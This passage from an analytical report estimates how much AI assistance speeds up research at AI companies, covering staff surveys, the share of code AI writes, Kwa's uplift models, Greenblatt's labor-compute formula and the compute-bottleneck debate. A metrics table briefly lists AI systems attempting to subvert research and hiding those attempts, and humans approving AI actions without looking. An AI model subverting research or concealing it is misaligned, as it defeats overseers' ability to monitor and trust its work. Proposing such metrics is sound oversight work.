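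The academic's choices imply that the website is worth at least 4 hours of ordinary work, or those hours would have been better spent on something else. It must also be worth less than 120 hours, or it would have been worth building by hand before AI. The value of the week's work has therefore risen by a factor between 1 and 3.9. The time-saving figure is at the top of that range because it counts the website as worth the full 120 hours it would take to build by hand. METR's mathematical note describes tasks like this, which nobody would have done without AI, as the worst case for such estimates.

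These limits assume that people spend their time well. Kwa points out that even the lower limit may fail if researchers use AI to write code because it's fun. METR's staff have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between tasks in a project and once to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. METR found that one staff member wouldn't have done 3.5 of eight code contributions without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

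Some extra work is valuable. For example, AI may make it practical to run an experiment that would have taken months to program by hand, and a measure based on old tasks would miss that benefit. METR showed that the gain in value lies between the savings on old tasks and the savings on new ones, so to get a useful range, a company would have to ask about both, or ask managers what the additional work was worth.

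### Comparing surveys over time

Staff who exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work can still report the relative change correctly. If everyone overestimates the speedup by a factor of 1.5, a true rise from 2x to 3x will be reported as a rise from 3x to 4.5x. The reported speedups are too high, but the 50% increase is correct. A company can therefore track changes in the speedup by asking the same people the same question at regular intervals, provided their tendency to exaggerate stays the same.

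Anthropic's published figures don't meet these conditions. The respondents were first heavy users, then a mixed group of 16, and then 130 people on Slack, and nobody has published the question behind the last two figures. The rise from 2 to 12 probably reflects some real improvement, since much other evidence also suggests one, but it can't show how much.

The tendency to exaggerate may also grow as AI improves. Suppose a better model lets the academic spend the same 4 hours on a more elaborate website that would have taken 400 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 436 hours without AI, so the reported speedup rises from 3.9 times to 10.9 times. If the elaborate site is hardly more useful than the simple one, the value of the week's work has barely changed. Staff at an AI company could in principle go from reporting a 4-times speedup to an 11-times speedup in the same way, without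 research getting much faster. Asking about the value of the work would reduce this problem, but people find such questions harder to answer.

METR asked about three dates in identical wording. The median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, reported a twofold gain in March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain in March 2027. The question and the sample were the same for each date, but respondents gave all three answers at once, so their memory of 2025 may depend on what they now believe about AI's progress. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their answer for March 2027 matches their forecast.

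Staff may find it easier to compare models and tools they have used recently than to estimate their productivity gain, which requires imagining how they would work with no AI at all. In Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, no participant rated the improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. In the survey on Opus 4.5, most participants would rather have lost access to the new model than to Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the software around the model contributed more to the productivity gain than the model itself.

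Staff can also describe weaknesses that a single number doesn't show. Anthropic's respondents reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes completed a week of junior-level work in less than a day with some help. But they also said it had trouble revising its plans in response to new information, lost track of large codebases and missed simple solutions. Repeated surveys could show whether these complaints disappear as models improve, and researchers could compare the answers with the mistakes models make in actual work. METR's November assessment used staff surveys, interviews with about 15 employees, and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing.

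## What company records of code, computing and headcount show

AI companies' systems log every change to the code, every job that runs on their chips and the hours that AI agents work, and their accounts show what they spend on people and computing. Unlike surveys, these records don't rely on staff estimates or require anyone to imagine working without AI. But analysts need further assumptions to estimate research progress from lines of code, hours and dollars.

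### What companies publish and what they keep private

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, and one from logs of researchers' time. The other six come from records that companies already have or could start to keep. The last column gives the paper's rating of how sensitive each would be.

| Record | Possible sign of automation or weaker oversight | Why it could mislead | Sensitivity |
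|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | More defects get past reviewers | Existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Incidents become more frequent or severe | AI systems may hide their attempts | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between them | Funding, hiring conditions and strategy also change headcount | Moderate to high |
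| Division of computing power among activities | More goes to AI agents inside the company | Customer demand and efficiency also affect the division | High |
| Computing as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs and chip prices also raise it | Moderate |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | The list grows | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking | Moderate to high |

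Companies publish test results most readily, although they may leave out weak ones. Anthropic has also published staff surveys. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing they used for pre-training, the main training run, though the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. They also want outsiders to check the figures, because a company that fears regulation could understate how much it has automated.

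Outside evaluators have seen some of the private records. METR spent 11 weeks on its November assessment of Anthropic, according to Lorica. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company's February risk report had also relied on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but cannot repeat much of the analysis.

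### Staff, spending and chips

A growing research staff is weak evidence against automation. If AI did most of the research, a company could get the same work done with fewer people, but headcount may stay high, or even rise, until AI can do nearly everything. As in the O-ring model, automating other tasks makes the people who still choose research directions more valuable, so the company has reason to hire more of them.

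The capital share of research spending is the fraction that goes to computing. Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing and $100 million on staff, a capital share of 75%. If it replaces half its staff with AI agents that cost $50 million to run, the share rises to 87.5%. If it instead keeps all its staff and triples its computing budget to pay for a larger training run, the share rises even more, to 90%, although the company has automated nothing.

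Public accounts contain only some of the figures needed to calculate the capital share. Anthropic had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An analyst would also need to know how much of that went to research rather than to serving customers, and what the company paid its researchers.

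A breakdown of computing by activity would help distinguish the two cases in the example, because more computing for internal AI agents would suggest automation, while more for training would not. Chan and colleagues propose comparing the computing that agents use inside the company with the computing that serves customers, since both tend to grow with the company.

Companies keep this breakdown private because competitors can learn from even a small part of it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI later reported that the chips allocated to these models in a set of training workloads fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, but a competitor could calculate the ratio between the two allocations. The increase equaled about 50% of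 Astra's original allocation (85% of 59.2%) and 17.2% of the other models', so the other models must have started with about three times as many chips as Astra.

### How long OpenAI's agents work

OpenAI's September 2026 report also compares the working time of its AI agents with that of its research staff. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. That is about 25 hours, equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

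This figure measures running time rather than human-equivalent productivity, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. If one agent takes two hours to finish a task that would take a person eight, and another works for eight hours and fails, the two have run for 1.25 workdays and produced one workday's worth of output. If both had failed, the running time would be the same and the output would be zero.

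Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The comparison is also imprecise because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data cover most but not all use of agents.

Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By June, daily users at the 99th percentile across the whole company regularly ran agents for more than 60 hours a day in total, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). A small group could therefore account for much of the 3.1.

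AI use can grow far faster than research. In OpenAI's research department, median AI use, measured by the amount of text the models produced, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI also reports that Codex, its coding agent, produces 99.8% of the company's weekly AI output. That figure compares Codex with the company's other AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, not with human work.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than running time. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI also had far more computing power. Researchers with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because the work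 that agents can't do will hold it back.

### What share of the code AI writes

The best-known company record is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the lines that staff merged into the main codebase before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google reported early in 2026 that AI generated 50% of its new code.

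These figures may not be comparable, because each depends on which code and teams a company counts. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then added that this was true of many teams but "not uniformly." Redwood Research concluded in October 2025 that the 90% figure wasn't true of the company as a whole.

The definition matters more as the share approaches 100%. Dividing all the code by the part people write would imply that they are five times as productive when AI writes 80% of it and ten times as productive at 90%, so a change in which files count could double the estimated gain. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of little value. A reader objected that the quality of merged code would then have to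 have fallen a great deal, since developers at good companies are responsible for what they merge, but well-written code can still have little value.

### Eight times as much code per person

The amount of code each person merges is more useful because it can be compared with the amount before AI. At Anthropic, this amount was steady from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

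Together, the two records suggest that the 80% share is too low. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the lines, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times as much code as an engineer used to merge in total, but Anthropic's staff now write little code by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that its system misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code generated by other software.

Anthropic considers the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, partly because staff use Claude for work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody at Anthropic had thought them worth that much of an engineer's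 time.

Code quality has probably improved. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree. In May, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

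### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what serial labor uplift an eightfold increase in merged code implies for Anthropic's researchers.

Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. The value of research is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI doesn't help with the other work, O stays the same and the uplift is the increase in code to the power β. With half of the time spent on coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The same formula gives 1.58 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.41 for the first quarter of 2026.

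The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI is a guess. Kwa chose it because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, and thinks a more thorough analysis should vary it. This choice affects the uplift more than most of the refinements that follow. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took one third of researchers' time, 2.30 if it took 40%, and 3.48 if it took 60%.

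### Why the elasticity hardly changes the answer

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula that allows any constant elasticity, σ:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

If AI makes coding g times as fast per hour, and researchers divide their time to produce the most value, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

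Anthropic hasn't published g, but an analyst can calculate it from the increase in code, M, by choosing a value for the elasticity, σ. M depends on both the speed of coding and the hours researchers spend on it, and the formulas imply that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). If M is 8 and σ is 2, then U = (g+1)/2 and g²/U = 8, so g is 4.83 and U is 2.91.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
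|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend more hours coding. They then need only a modest speedup per hour to produce eight times as much code, but they benefit from that speedup for most of the day. When code is a poor substitute, they move their time to other work. Producing that much code in the few remaining hours requires an enormous speedup, which benefits them mainly by freeing time.

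An estimate based on coding speed would vary much more with the elasticity. If Anthropic had instead reported an eightfold speedup per hour, the uplift would be 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa therefore prefers data on code output to data on coding speed.

The cancellation is partly a coincidence, because it works best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the mathematical constant e), which is close to 8. If output reached 30 times its old level, the same formulas would give uplifts of 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5 for elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. Code output at Anthropic more than tripled in the first half of 2026, so the method may soon depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

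Perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero, don't fit the data. Under that assumption, researchers who spent half their time coding before AI could at most have doubled the amount of code they produced. To produce eight times as much, they would need to have spent at least seven eighths of their time coding.

Kwa also thinks elasticities below 0.5 are implausible, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and to take up less than 17% of the working week. Anthropic could check this by measuring how staff spend their time. If coding still took about half of their time, the elasticity would be close to 1.

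All of this assumes that researchers write more code because it makes their research more valuable. If they write code they don't need, code output can grow eightfold even when code and other work are strict complements. In that case the data would not constrain the elasticity, and the uplift could be well below 2.

### Routine code and wordy code

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. In a second version of the model, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes types, which are hard to substitute for each other, and the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

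Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. If AI makes low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, output rises eightfold, and about three quarters of the new lines are low-stakes. The value of the code rises only about 6.2-fold, because the company has more routine code than it can make good use of. The uplift is then 2.49. Kwa finds it plausible that low-stakes code used to take between 30% and 90% of coding time, which gives an uplift of 2.66 at 30% and 2.33 at 90%.

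AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial in early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the true increase is 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold. The two-part model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

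Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. By the end of 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and output was 2.5 times its old level. The models released since then don't seem much wordier, yet output has risen by another factor of 3.2. Even if all of the earlier increase were padding, the square-root rule would give an uplift of about 1.8 for the rest. But people who produce code faster than they can read it may stop noticing padding, so wordiness could have grown along with output.

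### Code that contributes little to research

Some of the extra code does something new but hardly helps research. As with the academic's website, the time people choose to spend on it sets a lower limit on its value. A tool that takes an hour to build with AI instead of 25 hours by hand should be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, or 4% of the time it would take by hand. Most people at METR get smaller speedups than this on such tools, so their tools must be worth more than 4% of that time.

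That limit is too low to support the estimate by itself. If three of the eight units of code are as valuable as before and the other five are worth 10% as much, the total is worth 3.5 units. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of 1.87.

People also don't always use their time well, and may code because it is fun, convenient or encouraged by company policy. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines of code, but a rising line count is easier to see than a better research decision. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI gets better at coding, whereas wordy code should inflate the count by a more constant factor.

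The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the preceding twelve months, so it doesn't separate researchers from other staff. A few prolific people can raise it, and a salesperson who starts to code would probably lower it. Anthropic also merges code for products such as Claude Code, which can bring in customers without speeding up research. Kwa accepts that research would have accelerated less if most of the gain were in jobs outside research.

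Other considerations point to a higher uplift. In the model, AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Code output was also probably still growing during the second quarter, and may have passed ten times its old level by the end of June. Weighing all this, Kwa puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 and considers a figure below 2 unlikely.

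Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. Rush is more concerned about whose code the metric covers, and gives more weight to the combined effect of the possible errors. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. By the square-root rule, the uplift would then be about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess in April.

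Neither correction is extreme, and Kwa's central figure for wordiness is higher than the one Rush uses. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the new code is useful, which outsiders can't determine from a count of lines. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by sampling old and new code, removing every line that isn't needed, and asking the researchers which of the remaining programs they had used.

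## Converting faster researchers into faster AI progress

Estimates such as Kwa's 2.5 describe how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become. AI progress has sped up by a smaller factor, because it also depends on computing power.

If the SmolLM3 team worked four times as fast with the same chips, it could prepare four times as many ablations, but most would have to wait for a free chip. The researchers could use the extra time to choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or stop hopeless runs early. How much faster the research would go depends on how well this extra work can replace computing power.

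### Greenblatt's formula

Greenblatt's formula, from the note for Redwood Research, starts from an easy case. If staff worked ten times as fast and also had ten times as much experiment compute, research would go about ten times as fast. (This ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.) The exponents on labor and compute should therefore add up to 1:

research speed-up = (serial labor uplift)^0.55 × (change in experiment compute)^0.45

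With the same compute, a fourfold labor uplift makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. If better methods supply two thirds of progress and larger training runs supply the rest, overall progress is (2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3, or about 1.76, times as fast, which Greenblatt gives as 1.75. Doubling the speed of overall progress would require research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labor uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

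The table repeats the calculation for Greenblatt's alternative exponents, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Labor exponent | Research speed-up from a 4-fold uplift | Overall progress speed-up | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |

The exponent matters even more to anyone who estimates staff productivity from the pace of progress, as Cotra did. Depending on the exponent, a doubling of the overall pace could mean that staff are 3.7 times as productive or 21 times as productive.

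Greenblatt gives no data for the exponents, but two rough checks point to the low end. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute, which leaves 0.3 for labor.

The other check uses budgets, because in a competitive market a company that divides its money well spends it in proportion to the exponents. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that AI companies spend 59% to 75% of their research money on computing and the rest on researchers. A labor exponent of one third would mean that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 16. But the market for AI chips is not very competitive. Payrolls also reflect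 the value of hiring one more person, and speeding up the existing staff is worth more than that, so the exponent for serial uplift should be somewhat higher than the payroll share.

The formula also assumes that AI assistance leaves experiment compute unchanged, although AI agents run on chips that could have run experiments. If a company moved a fifth of its experiment chips to agents, the research speed-up from a fourfold uplift would fall from 2.14 to 1.94. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and AI agents as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could clear up.

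### How much progress comes from better methods

Published growth rates imply that better methods account for less of AI progress than Greenblatt's two-thirds share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods have reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2 to 6 a year. Because the two effects multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which gives methods 30% to 53% of progress. At those shares, doubling the overall pace would take a labor uplift of about 7 to 14 instead of 5.3.

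The share could be higher, because the growth rates are uncertain. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that methods and data together improve efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. At tenfold, the share would be 59%, and it would reach two thirds if training compute grew only 3.2-fold a year. Ho notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

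### How much uplift would double the pace

Other conversions give different answers, partly because they measure different things. Kwa guesses that a labor uplift of about 3.5 would be enough for a doubling. The estimate uses Greenblatt's exponents but counts only research speed, not larger training runs.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has built a model that predicts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Greenblatt's understanding is that overall progress in this model doubles at an uplift of about 8. In Greenblatt's formula, that would correspond to a labor exponent of 0.44. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", according to *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, coding improvements also matter less and less as experiment compute becomes the limit.

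Anthropic's figure is much higher, at about 40, which is ten times the gain its staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card explains that researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale, but it doesn't give the formula. Greenblatt's formula gives 40 only with a labor exponent of 0.25, slightly below the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

The two estimates may be closer than they look. The system card describes the gain as "on individual tasks", which could mean it applies to only part of the work. If those tasks used to take half of researchers' time, the square-root rule from the example of ten researchers turns a 40-fold gain on them into a serial uplift of 6.3. With Greenblatt's constants, that would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. Under the same assumption, the reported fourfold gain would give a serial uplift of 2 and make progress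 only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish its model, even informally, or have outsiders review it, because the company seems to be using it to decide how worried to be.

All these conversions describe AI's contribution with compute held fixed, but compute is also growing. Kwa estimates that it grows threefold a year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth would raise total research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year even without AI assistance. If compute grew eightfold in two years while the labor uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as high, but AI assistance would account for a factor of only 2. Some of the added input would be needed to maintain the old pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

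### Is compute a bottleneck?

Greenblatt's formula assumes that more labor always helps, even with a fixed number of chips. Erdil and Barnett dispute this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that researchers need data from experiments as well as ideas, so even an enormous automated workforce would soon have to wait for more chips.

They point out that, of the kinds of software they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each increasing by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. Programming libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the work of research without causing an explosion of progress. Nobody had measured the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute well, so they look to other industries. One estimate of the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing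 is 0.7.

The table estimates how much a speedup in researchers' work would speed up AI progress, using the constant-elasticity formula that Kwa applied to code. It assumes that labor and compute are equally important at the start, compute stays fixed, and methods account for two thirds of progress.

| Elasticity | Research speed-up at 4 times the labor | At 1,000 times | With unlimited labor | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
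|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 32 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 31.6 | No limit | 6.3 |

The elasticity makes little difference at a fourfold uplift, so the dispute over bottlenecks is mostly about a future in which AI does the work of thousands or millions of researchers. The exponent in Greenblatt's formula matters more for the uplifts that companies report now.

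In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to Erdil and Barnett that the ceilings in the upper rows are implausibly low. With an elasticity close to the manufacturing estimate, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Yet in a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company's progress would already be six times as fast if its typical researchers were as good as its best one.

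Davidson also doubts that elasticity estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Most come from data where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to be lower over short periods, because a factory with twice as many workers needs time to reorganize, whereas AI researchers that think quickly might reorganize within weeks. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no close equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

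Better methods also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use a sizable fraction of the computing of the largest training runs. Such experiments grow along with the frontier models, so more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed.

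One commenter on Davidson's post argued that history rules out a low elasticity. The formula treats labor and compute alike, so a low elasticity also limits how much additional compute can help. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while human labor grew by only three or four. If the elasticity were low, labor would have become a severe bottleneck and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share did not shrink. This objection is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters, because their number has not grown the way total compute has.

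### Inputs that grew together

Past growth can't settle the dispute because companies increased compute and staff at the same time. From OpenAI's figures since late 2022, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models rose about threefold.

OpenAI's total research input grew 3.2-fold a year if the labor exponent is 0.3, and 2.7-fold if it is 0.7. If labor and compute were strict complements, the scarcer one would have limited growth, and the input might have grown only 2.3-fold. Any of these three rates could have produced a threefold gain in efficiency. Nobody has independently measured how much harder each further gain has become, so an analyst can fit the data with any exponent by adjusting the assumed difficulty.

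Modelers have treated experiment bottlenecks in opposite ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment compute the only input to better algorithms, so in its model faster researchers would not speed up progress at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor and leaves experiment bottlenecks to future research.

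To separate the effects of researchers and chips on AI progress, an analyst would need cases where one grew without the other, such as a company that froze hiring while its supply of chips tripled. Even then, the analyst would have to rule out other causes. For example, a company with a very promising new method might buy chips and hire people because it expected progress to speed up.

### Two estimates from the same data

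Prices can help avoid this problem. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company that can easily replace labor with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee. If pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee would stay the same with an elasticity of substitution of 0, rise tenfold with an elasticity of 1, and rise a hundredfold with an elasticity of 2.

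*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this method to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Its first calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

The second calculation replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labor and experiments almost perfect complements. The two results differ because chips became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at a fixed fraction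 of their size costs ten times as much. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests researchers couldn't do without them.

Random error can't explain the gap between the two estimates. Even with the wider margin of error that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate has a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9, and the second is below about 0.7. The answer depends on which definition of the input is right. They leave that open, but note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result.

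The data are also poor. No company publishes its research compute for every year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was always one third of training compute. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

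The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labor and compute weak complements. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but only an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research speed.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. The SmolLM3 team had partial success with small ablations, which reliably ruled out bad ideas but could not confirm good ones.

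### Methods that need larger training runs

Ho describes a different bottleneck, in training compute rather than experiment compute. Some improvements in method help large models far more than small ones. One study compared a modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times as many operations.

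Some methods bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales, so a company that adopts one keeps gaining efficiency as its training runs grow, even if its researchers discover nothing new. Analysts have usually counted these gains as progress in methods. In the study Ho cites, most of the gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

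If this is right, Greenblatt's formula overstates the effect of faster researchers on AI progress. Suppose a third of the progress it attributes to methods comes from larger training runs instead. A fourfold labor uplift would then make overall progress 1.51 times as fast, rather than 1.76 times, and doubling the pace would require an 8.5-fold uplift.

Ho does not consider the study conclusive. It trained only small models and extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude. Ho also believes that much of recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale. Ho still expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but sees about a 15% chance that automated research could improve software by a factor of 100,000 in a year. Although Ho and Davidson differ in their arguments, Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for a gain of that size without more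 hardware.

### Testing the trade-off directly

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how much they achieve. Because the budgets would be random, the results would not depend on how companies have grown in the past. Testing whether findings from small experiments hold for the largest models is harder, because a full-scale test needs as much compute as a leading company's main training run.

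Evaluators can already vary how much an AI researcher thinks while keeping its experiment compute fixed. *TasteVal* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5.0. In one setting, the model had to produce at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other text before it could sit idle during an experiment. It then did as well as it would otherwise have done with 1.38 times the experiment compute. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped, although the model did better with more thinking across the four settings tested. The extra thinking also raised the total cost by 53%. The same money could have bought at least 53% more experiment compute, so the extra thinking would mainly be worth buying for a company that can't get more chips.

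## METR's 2026 measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

Analysts have to convert estimates based on tasks, surveys or lines of code into a pace of AI progress, and each step adds uncertainty. They can also measure whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to, and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

### One scale for hundreds of benchmarks

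The first requirement is a scale that works for several years of models. A single benchmark, or standard test, can't provide one, because a test that challenged the models of 2024 is too easy for those of 2026. Epoch AI therefore created the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

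The index uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. It gives each model an ability, A, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results. In a common version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D))),

where k determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The table shows the expected scores on two invented benchmarks if k is 0.1.

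| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 100) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 120) |
|---|---|---|
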